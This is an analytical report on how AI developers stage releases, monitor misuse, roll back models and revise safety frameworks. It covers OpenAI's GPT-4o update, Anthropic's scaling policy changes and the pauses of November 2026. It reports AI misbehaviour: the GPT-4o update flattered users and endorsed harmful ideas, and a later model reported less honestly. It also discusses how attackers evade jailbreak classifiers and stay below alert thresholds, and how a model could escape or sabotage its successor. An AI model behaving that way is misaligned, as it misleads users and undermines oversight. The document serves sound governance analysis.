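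Glasswing probably supplied little of the evidence about safeguards, because Anthropic chose the member organisations and they had every reason to behave well. Their work showed which flaws the model could find and how slowly people repair them, but not whether a determined member of the public could get past Fable 5's classifiers. A developer learns about misuse from a staged release only if some of the people it admits try to misuse the model, so it also needs to hire people to attack the safeguards.

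The project did give defenders a head start. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and thought those companies might release them without safeguards. If the head start was the main purpose, an obvious criterion for widening access would have been the share of serious flaws that maintainers had repaired. By 22 May, they had repaired 14 per cent of those Anthropic had reported.

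Anthropic has since widened access to the less restricted versions too. After the US government's suspension of Mythos 5 ended, the company restored it to a set of American organisations. It later opened programmes that let security teams and life scientists apply for advanced abilities. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, by mid-November vetted organisations had Mythos 5.2, and Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, was available more widely.

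### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Anthropic staged the release of Mythos Preview because it expected serious misuse. By contrast, OpenAI expected an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, to have little effect, so it didn't announce it in advance. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users by flattering and agreeing with them.

OpenAI updates such a model partly through reinforcement learning, with separate reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal,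 which had been limiting sycophancy.

The new version then went through the usual checks. Its results generally looked good, even on behaviour, in offline evaluations, where OpenAI runs a model on prepared sets of questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, so they weren't designed to catch a model that flattered ordinary users.

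Experienced OpenAI staff also talk to each new model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy either, although staff had discussed the risk and researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model.

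The scores were good, but people the company trusted had made a vague complaint. The company relied on the scores and began the rollout on Thursday 24 April.

The user trial was a particularly poor test for sycophancy, because many people enjoy flattery and a model can do better in such a trial by flattering them. Giving the update to a hundred times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident that people liked it.

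The rollout finished on Friday, and OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring how people used the model and what they said about it. By Sunday the company could see a problem with the model, which was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes it as endorsing harmful ideas.

Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The episode lasted about five days, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

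OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed the company's excessive focus on short-term feedback and didn't mention the testers. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin". He much preferred the longer one of 2 May, which reminded him of a good postmortem after a service outage. The second account is more useful to other developers because it includes OpenAI's mistaken decision to launch despite a warning.

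OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before every launch. It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds to block a launch; until then, it had mostly used its tests of hallucination and deception to track progress. It committed to blocking a launch based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if user trials looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model in an early "alpha" phase. It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

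Some of these promises are hard to reconcile with criteria fixed in advance, because nobody can write a pass mark for whether a model feels slightly off. But a developer can decide beforehand what will happen when testers object. For example, it could delay any launch that two out of ten testers oppose until someone has turned their complaint into a test and run it. This rule might have delayed OpenAI's April 2025 launch by a week.

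OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an assessment of how well these changes have worked. The best evidence that it takes them seriously is its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's behaviour. It later released GPT-6.2 Astra even though that model's reporting was less honest, which suggests that worse behaviour in one respect doesn't always block a launch. Both were major models, whereas the failure in 2025 involved an update that OpenAI thought was minor. If testers have stopped similar updates since then, the public probably wouldn't know.

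### Logs, alerts and investigations

Users could see GPT-4o's flattery for themselves, but a criminal who finds a way past a classifier has good reason to keep it secret, so the developer has to search for such misuse.

A developer can investigate only what it has logged. Anthropic keeps customers' data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default, for safety monitoring. Without such records, investigators could miss an attacker who splits a task into harmless-looking requests and spreads them over a week. But many companies don't want a supplier to store their confidential code. Anthropic is preparing a system that automatically monitors prompts and responses stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is ready, eligible security customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would store nothing can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic therefore has very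 little to investigate for some users of its most capable cyber model, although it has checked who they are.

Next, something has to alert the developer to a problem. O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic checks on a model's inputs and outputs, repeated tests of the deployed version, and research into detecting unusual activity inside the model while it computes an answer. OpenAI's monitor for Astra, which can pause a conversation, is an automatic check of this kind. A developer can also learn of problems from users, news reports and outside researchers. Anthropic, for instance, has opened a programme on the HackerOne platform for researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

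A developer has to set its alert threshold according to how many alerts its staff can check. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one harmless use in 1,000. At a billion uses a day, it would produce about a million false alerts daily. If each took five minutes to check, the developer would need more than 10,000 full-time reviewers. It therefore has to leave most alerts to software and send people only the worst, such as repeated attempts from the same account. A patient attacker may be able to stay below a threshold set high enough for the staff to cope.

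O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving the investigation to a security operations centre, a team that typically works around the clock. An analyst first decides whether the alert is a real incident, a false alarm or approved activity, such as a security firm testing a client's defences. The team deals with the most harmful incidents first. In a serious case, the analyst tells the centre's director, who can alert the company's head of information security and call an emergency meeting.

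The team may not want to block a suspect immediately, since it could learn more about their aims by watching them. But some kinds of content, such as an explanation of how to design a new pathogen, have to be stopped automatically by a filter, because it is too late to act once the user has read the answer.

The developer may also have to report the incident. O'Brien and colleagues say the developer should immediately alert the relevant authorities and other companies whose models could have the same weakness. The EU Code's deadlines start only when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a slow investigation also delays the legally required report.

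Officials and developers would find these reports easier to use if they agreed on how serious a jailbreak was. When Fable 5 returned after its suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Reviewers add up scores for:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has;
- how many kinds of target or attack it works for;
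- how easily someone could turn it into a working attack; and
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

Reviewers may raise the level that results from their scores if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it. This is a good rule for a company assessing its own product, although reviewers can still choose low scores in the first place.

Another weakness of the first score is that it depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it. Like any measure of marginal risk, the score would also fall if a rival released a model that found new flaws freely.

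### Restricting or withdrawing a model

Once a developer has confirmed a problem, it has several options short of withdrawing the model. O'Brien and colleagues divide the possible responses into five groups:

| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Ban an account, or serve only approved customers |
| Limit the amount of use | Cap the number of prompts per hour or the number of users |
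| Restrict abilities or features | Filter answers, stop customers from retraining the model, or shorten the text it can consider at once |
| Restrict purposes | Prohibit high-stakes applications, or cut off web browsing and other tools |
| Shut down | Remove the model from the market, turn off its computers, or delete it |

A developer can combine these. In the example of the political group, the company restores the old hourly limit but exempts emergency services and other customers whose loss of access could endanger lives. It then spends several months identifying the culprits and improving its tracking before lifting the limit again.

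In one hypothetical example of a full withdrawal, someone leaks the weights of one company's model, and attackers use it to develop ways around the filters on another company's stronger model. The second company can't block the new techniques fast enough. It considers limiting the service to approved customers, but attackers could use the leaked model, which is also good at hacking, to break into those customers' accounts. The company therefore withdraws the model for everyone. Users with the most critical needs switch to weaker systems or human operators.

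Shutting down a model could itself cause serious harm if a power company or hospital depended on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its language model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that few businesses had come to rely on either by then. A model that has been on sale for a year is much harder to withdraw, and customers may move to a less careful competitor. A developer can make the decision to withdraw easier by reserving the right in its contracts to restrict the model and by agreeing on backup systems before launch.

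Someone also needs the authority to stop the model at any hour. O'Brien and colleagues leave companies to decide who, but they describe Toyota's production lines, where any worker can pull a cord to halt work. A similar arrangement would suit AI developers. Launching a model could require several people to agree, while any one of them could suspend it for a few hours, since a short unnecessary suspension usually does much less harm than a delay during an attack.

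A rollback can't retrieve answers that people have already received. It also doesn't help if the earlier version has the same weakness, so the fifth group of responses includes withdrawing previous versions along with the current one.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers set thresholds for these responses in advance. They suggest that a company hold an emergency meeting if there is evidence that someone is using its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company would then limit the model to safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous generation until it had fixed the problem.

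No major developer appears to have published a measured level at which it would withdraw a model. The EU's Code leaves that level to the developer, and OpenAI promises in its legal framework a reassessment but not a withdrawal. In explaining its jailbreak scale, Anthropic doesn't name a level at which it would take Fable 5 offline. OpenAI said it rolled back GPT-4o because the model's behaviour "wasn't meeting our expectations".

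Developers have a good reason to keep alert thresholds secret. An attacker who knew that five blocked requests in an hour would alert the staff could stop at four. But an attacker gains much less from knowing how widespread a problem must be before the developer withdraws the model.

A rollback criterion for common faults would be fairly easy to write. OpenAI could have decided to reverse the GPT-4o update if sycophantic answers were at least twice as frequent as before in a random sample of 10,000 conversations. If the old rate was 1 per cent, the threshold would have been 200 such answers, compared with about 100 before the update, a difference that chance alone would almost never produce. With ChatGPT's traffic, OpenAI could have collected the sample within hours of launch, though it would have needed a definition of sycophancy that graders could apply consistently.

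A trigger based on the number of confirmed misuse cases can't be relied on to prevent a catastrophe, because the first confirmed case may be the catastrophe. An earlier trigger is needed, such as the discovery of a universal jailbreak that the developer can't block within 24 hours.

### When the weights are public

All these responses depend on the developer controlling access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues leave open-source models out of their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. Once the weights are public, the developer has no logs or alerts, and it can't ban users or recall their copies.

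The criteria before launch therefore have to cover everything that monitoring and rollback would otherwise handle. The developer should test the model as an attacker could set it up, with no classifier, its refusals trained away and the best available tools. A high refusal rate should count for almost nothing. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data may count for more, but only if the model still lacks the dangerous ability after testers try to train it in.

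Criteria for publishing a model's weights also have to cover a much longer period. If there is a 2 per cent chance each month that someone will discover a technique that makes a model dangerous, the chance over three years is about 52 per cent. A developer that runs the model on its own computers might block the technique or withdraw the model within a day of learning about it. If the developer has published the weights, the danger lasts for as long as people keep copies. A safety margin that is adequate for a model the developer hosts may therefore be far too small for one whose weights are published.

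A developer can still stage such a release by offering the model through its own service for some months before publishing the weights. It would learn about ordinary failures and new uses while it could still correct them. It would learn much less about what people can do by retraining the model, because most users of a hosted service can't freely alter the model. To learn that, it would have to give the weights to trusted testers and accept some risk of theft or a leak.

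The leak in O'Brien and colleagues' example also shows that a public model can weaken the safeguards on other models. The developer should therefore test whether its model can help people break into competitors' systems, as well as what the model can do by itself.

Project Glasswing suggests another criterion, the state of the world's defences. Before publishing the weights of a model that is good at finding software flaws, a developer could use it to search important programs and wait until maintainers have fixed, say, 90 per cent of the serious flaws it finds. Some flaws would remain, and many users would be slow to install the fixes. Waiting too long would keep the model from defenders who want to run it on their own machines, but the developer could correct that mistake at any time by publishing the weights.

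## Whether developers have kept to their written criteria

A developer's written commitments on launches, monitoring and withdrawal restrain it only if outsiders could detect a breach. A company might keep every commitment in its framework because it behaves well, because the commitments are too vague to break, or because it rewrites them before they restrict what it wants to do. To tell these apart, an outsider has to look at what the documents say, what companies did at particular launches, and when they changed the rules.

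### How much the frameworks commit companies to

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. They did the work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, and took their standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the company's decisions.

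Each criterion has a checklist. One criterion is whether a company has stated the most risk it will accept in each field, even if only by describing a scenario. A framework scores 0 per cent if it doesn't mention this, 50 per cent if it covers it decently but with important gaps, and 100 per cent if its coverage is exemplary. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher gave the first score, and two others reviewed it.

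Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33. Cohere scored lowest, at 8, and the median was 18. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most developers could improve a great deal by adopting what others already do.

The results for the criteria closest to a launch decision vary widely:

| What the framework should contain | How the twelve companies scored |
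|---|---|
| A protocol for go/no-go decisions | Ten scored 50% or more, and six of those scored 75% |
| A commitment to halt work if safeguards fall short | Four scored 50%, and the other eight 25% or less |
| A defined limit on acceptable risk | All scored below 25% |
| Measurable pass marks for safeguards against misuse | None scored above 10% |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | All scored 0% |

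Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon scored 75 per cent on their go/no-go protocols because they set out who decides and on what basis. But few companies say what result would force the decision, so an auditor could usually confirm only that the right people had made it. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though as Stelling and colleagues point out, the law does not make clear what counts as a violation.

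Some of the marks are debatable. The low score for measurable pass marks seems harsh on xAI, whose 2025 framework set a numerical limit on answers to restricted queries. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24 per cent. It includes the quotation and reasoning behind each of its 780 marks, so readers can check them.

A more serious limit is that the study grades companies' documents, which are weak evidence of their conduct. A careful company that publishes little will score badly. A company could also earn good marks for having a capability threshold, even if the threshold is far too high to catch a dangerous model. The ranking also depends on what the graders count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21 per cent against 20, because Meta makes more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, which also looks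 at how companies behave, gives Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5.

### Promises that companies missed

A broken commitment is easiest to spot when a developer promised to publish a document and didn't. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it wasn't a frontier model.

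OpenAI's defence may be correct, but if nobody has defined "frontier model" precisely, a company can decide at each launch whether its promise applies, and so avoid the promise without breaking it. A developer could prevent this by listing beforehand which releases need a report, including previews, cheaper versions and updates.

When a report is missing, outsiders also can't tell whether the developer skipped the tests or ran them and hasn't finished writing up the results. Skipping them is far worse, because the people who approved the launch would have had no results to consider. A company that has finished its tests should be able to publish at least the scores on the day of release.

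Other lapses come to light only if the company admits them. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and reported several:

- It had completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without amending the policy, which on one reading it should have done.
- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
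- The tests in one field weren't designed to provide the safety margin in the policy, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk. That is easy to accept for the three days, but less so for the weak testing, because a low score is much less reassuring when the test is weak. Anthropic thought a substantial underestimate was unlikely and had noted the gaps in its internal report.

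The company responded partly by loosening the policy. It extended the testing interval from three months to six, to avoid rushed work, and revised the safety margin text to acknowledge that its methods couldn't support confident predictions. Both changes were sensible, since thorough testing matters more than punctual testing. But a company that relaxes its rules after failing to meet them will look more compliant the next year even if its conduct stays the same.

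Anthropic's admissions also make companies hard to compare. Anthropic has a longer list of known lapses than most developers because it looked for them and published what it found. A developer that has never reported a late test may have had none, or may not keep track. Outsiders can count every company's missing model cards but not its poorly run evaluations.

Launches where a rule burdened the company provide better evidence of compliance. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them, and OpenAI restricted its own researchers when it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical. Both companies could plausibly have argued for a less demanding reading of their rules, but didn't.

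### Rules that changed as models approached them

Companies need to correct bad rules, so a change isn't suspicious by itself. Changing a limit is more worrying if a model has just reached it or is about to.

xAI's record is the clearest example. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyber evaluations, and the final framework of August 2025 left them out. xAI could reply that a draft isn't a promise, which is true, but a company publishes a draft to show how it expects to behave.

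In the August framework, xAI also weakened other parts of the draft, such as a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and replaced "would" with "may" in several places. By the end of June 2026, xAI had removed the framework's two numerical limits. It had already made an unwritten exception to one of them for Grok Code Fast 1.

Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. Version 2.0 gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research, while version 3.0 mentions only "historical rates". The company had also said it would update its safety cases through further testing, but now says it may do so if monitoring shows a need. No published evidence links these changes to a particular model, and Google DeepMind may have concluded that the old figures were wrong. But neither company explained its changes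 properly, so outsiders can't tell whether they were meant to correct the criteria or weaken them.

Anthropic has kept a public record of the versions of its safety policy, which makes changes easier to follow. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. The idea was that a company shouldn't reach one level of danger before it knows how to recognise the next. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without defining ASL-4.

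A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that Anthropic had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. The company later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model getting close to those thresholds, and that these were still missing. Anthropic didn't mention removing the promise in the main version history, but did in a marked-up copy linked from the same page.

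Anthropic had changed the rule seven months before the launch, so the launch did not violate its policy. But anyone who had read only the 2023 policy would have expected a safeguard that no longer existed.

Anthropic made a smaller amendment on 14 May 2025, the same month it released Claude Opus 4, narrowing the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The old text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee acting alone, and every insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic calls this a minor revision. The new text may have been a more honest description of what the company's security could do, but Anthropic made the change just before it had to meet the standard for the first time.

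It also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its changelog, it says the new wording matches the threat more closely. That could well be true, but a company that had seen an unfavorable test result would give the same explanation. It could remove the doubt by stating, with each change, which models it had already tested and whether any of their results would have been different under the old rule.

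### Anthropic's promise to pause

These adjustments all left the policy's central promise in place. As GovAI notes, Anthropic had committed to pause both development and deployment if its protections weren't ready in time. The rest of the policy depended on this commitment, because it gave the company a strong reason to finish its safeguards.

Anthropic's promise was never absolute. In version 2.2 of its policy, the last before the 2026 rewrite, the company said it would pause the training of more capable models. For models already in use, it promised only to act promptly to reduce the risk, with withdrawal as a last resort. It could also lower its required safeguards if a rival developed the same dangerous ability without equivalent protections, much as OpenAI can.

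Anthropic dropped the duty to pause in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In this version, Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At each capability threshold, it recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that its models won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own, but it makes some commitments that apply if it can be confident other developers are doing the same.

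Anthropic still makes some firm promises of its own. For models that could help people who have basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, it will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, including classifiers no weaker than its first-generation ones. Anthropic could break this promise, and an outsider with access could check whether it had.

Anthropic's recommendations for developers and its own commitments differ widely at the highest threshold, which covers AI that can compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models have security roughly equal to RAND's level 4, which is meant to resist most states' attacks. It commits itself to ambitious security research projects, complete logs of its AI development, and an internal team that finds more jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme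 combined. These plans are worthwhile, but a company could carry out all of them and still have inadequate security.

Two kinds of document have now largely replaced the duty to pause. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for improving safeguards. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments and promises to grade its progress openly. It says it will try not to make a goal easier merely because the company has failed to reach it. By April it had met two goals by launching its security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Both were early steps, and Anthropic replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the research itself.

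Anthropic must publish Risk Reports every three to six months explaining how dangerous its models are. They cover every model it offers to the public and any internal model that poses significant further risk, including any that does large-scale research without human help, which is a broader scope than most system cards have. But while the old policy required Anthropic to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, it now has to explain why it thinks the benefits are worth the risk. A company that expects enormous benefits can justify large risks this way.

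Some later amendments made the policy stricter. In version 3.2, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In version 3.1, Anthropic had clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, as any company can.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that one careful company can't make the world safe by pausing alone. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic adds that it can't yet specify which tests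 will show that a model has crossed the higher thresholds, or which safeguards will be enough.

The argument about rivals is stronger for some dangers than for others. A terrorist will use whichever model helps him most, so if a competitor's unprotected model is just as good, Anthropic's pause may prevent very little. But if the danger is that a developer's own model escapes during training or sabotages its successor, Anthropic would remove one source of accidents by not training such a model, whatever its rivals did. To justify training one, it would have to show that its presence at the frontier prevents more harm elsewhere than its own model might cause, which is much harder.

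Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and argued for the change, had earlier defended revising such policies in general. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024), he compared early safety commitments to the first version of a product. Companies would publish something vague and poorly justified, find out what was wrong with it, and keep improving it, because thorough research could take decades. He suggested that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their policies and whether they settle the open questions.

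In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written to defend the new version, he says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy at the start if he had expected people to treat every change as a betrayal. He thinks it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but not hard to change policies in general. He has a point, because a company that can never take back a mistaken promise will make only promises that don't constrain it.

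### The case against the change

Critics object most strongly that Anthropic let people believe it would keep its commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company abandoned many of them, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. In a second post on the new policy, he says that many people had relied on these promises when making important decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls asking Anthropic employees about the company's vaguer assurances. He says almost all of them replied that the scaling policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold Anthropic to it.

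This is hard to reconcile with the comparison to an early product. People expect a product to change, but they don't normally choose an employer or decide how much regulation to demand based on a product's first version. Anthropic did call its policy a living document from early on. Because of this, a reader could reasonably have expected the thresholds and tests to change, and still have been surprised when the policy dropped the duty to stop.

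Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and asked people to remember that he had called it empty. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of Zvi's post, a reader asked where he had said so in advance.

Anthropic's policy worked for Claude Opus 4, so calling it "empty" also goes too far. Compliance in that case took a few months of effort and annoyed some biologists. Nobody knows whether the policy would have worked if compliance had meant falling behind OpenAI, because Anthropic removed the rule before that happened.

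According to Anthropic, the situation in which a careful developer pauses while others race ahead "has not yet arisen", but it looked likely enough for the company to prepare. Anthropic therefore didn't break its promise at a launch, and even a criterion strictly defined in advance may change for later models. But that situation is the one people wanted the promise to cover.

Another rule was close to taking effect. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold. If a model did cross it, the old policy required an affirmative case showing how Anthropic had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic added that ruling out the threshold with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 covers much of what such a case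 would, so the company doesn't seem to have been avoiding the work. But the next model or the one after might well have triggered the old rule.

Anthropic handled the change better than xAI or Google DeepMind did theirs. Stelling and colleagues credit the company with explaining its reasoning publicly and at length, and anyone can compare the versions. This openness helps outsiders judge the change but doesn't let them prevent future ones.

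The law may not help much either. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet California's requirements, and Stelling and colleagues consider its scaling policy more comprehensive. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a sign that companies will write one document to satisfy the law and another that sets out their actual policy. If so, a company could be fined for breaking the modest commitments in its legal document but would still be free to rewrite the more ambitious ones in its own policy.

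### The pauses of November 2026

Anthropic slowed down even though it had given up its duty to pause nine months earlier. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced three measures in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

Of the measures, a hold on general release affects customers most directly. Scripps News reports that Anthropic has stopped releasing new advanced models to the general public so that its safety and security work can keep up. According to the blog Tech Trenches, the hold covers some of the newer models and will last until the classifiers that detect misuse improve. Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, is apparently not affected. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

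Anthropic has also delayed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WSOC-TV quotes Amodei as saying that no particular incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is using the delay to move more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It has also set up tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

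The last measure is that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt. Amodei wants to keep a new model from immediately speeding up the development of its successor, and METR's findings suggest that the concern is real. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI.

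A two-week wait won't slow research much in ordinary circumstances, because staff can keep using the previous model. If a new model made research 10 per cent faster than the old one, Anthropic would lose 1.4 days' worth of the old model's progress over the 14 days, which the new model could make up in a little over a day. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the wait would set Anthropic back by a week. The rule therefore delays research most when a model is a large improvement, which is also when the company most needs time to examine it. Even then the delay is short, and Amodei himself recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry.

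### What nobody outside can check

Tech Trenches, written by a software developer who uses Anthropic's products, asks how anyone outside the company would know that the training delay had happened. Nobody outside saw the original November date or will see training start in January, and Anthropic alone decides when the security and alignment work is good enough. The blog makes the same complaint about the 14 days, since Anthropic itself decides what counts as capabilities research and what counts as safety research. A project to make a model follow instructions more reliably could easily count as either.

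The blog provides some evidence that the delay is real. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, Anthropic said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining of a new model by more than a month to better protect its weights. Because a false statement in the prospectus could bring legal penalties, the blog's author believes that Anthropic did delay something. He objects that the company described the delay to investors as a risk and, five weeks later, to the public as leadership. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a delay made for safety can also cost money.

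He also points out that Anthropic's announcements about danger tend to come close to product launches or financial events, though he concedes that he can't prove anyone planned this. Anthropic had listed its shares only 11 days before the essay. They rose 15.9 per cent on the day the essay was published, so the delay doesn't seem to have alarmed investors. However, an index provider was adding the stock that day, which obliges some funds to buy it. Anthropic launched products and raised money so often in 2026 that it would have found it hard to publish anything at a time that wasn't close to one or the other.

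Outsiders can't confirm that Anthropic is keeping to its hold on public releases. They can see that no new model has appeared, but not whether the company is holding one back or hasn't finished it. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the detection rate that would end the hold, and OpenAI likewise gave no pass mark when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. If Anthropic's next model comes out in February, customers won't know whether the classifiers reached a target or the company decided to stop waiting.

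Zvi raises the same difficulty about Amodei's much larger promise that Anthropic would stop altogether if it concluded it couldn't build AI safely. Zvi sees no explanation of how the company would find this out, or why it would then stop. Without a stated test, the promise depends on the judgement of people who have staked their careers on the belief that Anthropic can build AI safely.

The delay also weakens part of Anthropic's case for version 3.0. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic still chose to wait, without any assurance that its rivals would. In February it could therefore have replaced the open-ended duty to pause with a limited one, such as a delay of up to six weeks whenever its safeguards fell short of a stated level. It would have risked no more than it later gave up voluntarily, and outsiders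 could have held it to that promise.

Outsiders could verify most of this without Anthropic publishing anything sensitive. Before a delay begins, the company could give METR, or another evaluator already working with it, the original schedule and the conditions for resuming. The evaluator could confirm the dates and say whether Anthropic met those conditions. For the 14-day wait, the evaluator could check computing records to see which projects used the new model. Amodei's essay allows for an evaluator to judge which research counts as safety work but, according to Tech Trenches, doesn't say that anyone will check whether the 14-day wait is observed.

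## Should release depend on thresholds fixed in advance?

Most frontier developers promise to test their models before release, but they disagree about how far the results should bind them. A developer could treat its written criteria as advice, to weigh on launch day along with everything else it knows. Or it could tie the launch to them, so that a model that fails stays unreleased whatever the people in charge think at the time. The argument for tying the launch goes like this:

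1. At launch, money and rivalry favour release more strongly than they did when the developer wrote its criteria.
2. Judgement under that pressure approves some models that the same people would have refused earlier.
3. Criteria fixed in advance can track the danger well enough.
4. Outsiders will see departures from the criteria, and departures will cost the developer something.

So developers should tie release to criteria fixed in advance.

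Someone could accept the first two premises and still reject the conclusion, because a company that follows a bad test may do more damage than a biased committee would. Fixed criteria also don't limit a company's discretion if nobody notices when it ignores them.

### Pressure at launch

When a company writes a launch criterion, the model it will apply to may not exist yet, and no customer is waiting for it. By launch day, the company has paid for the training, its sales staff have promised dates, and a rival may have just released something similar. The people deciding whether to launch know roughly what another month's delay would cost, but they can only guess at the harm the model might cause.

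Companies admit to this pressure. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that, before listing its shares in November, Anthropic repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests. OpenAI said that pausing its most capable models in September came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

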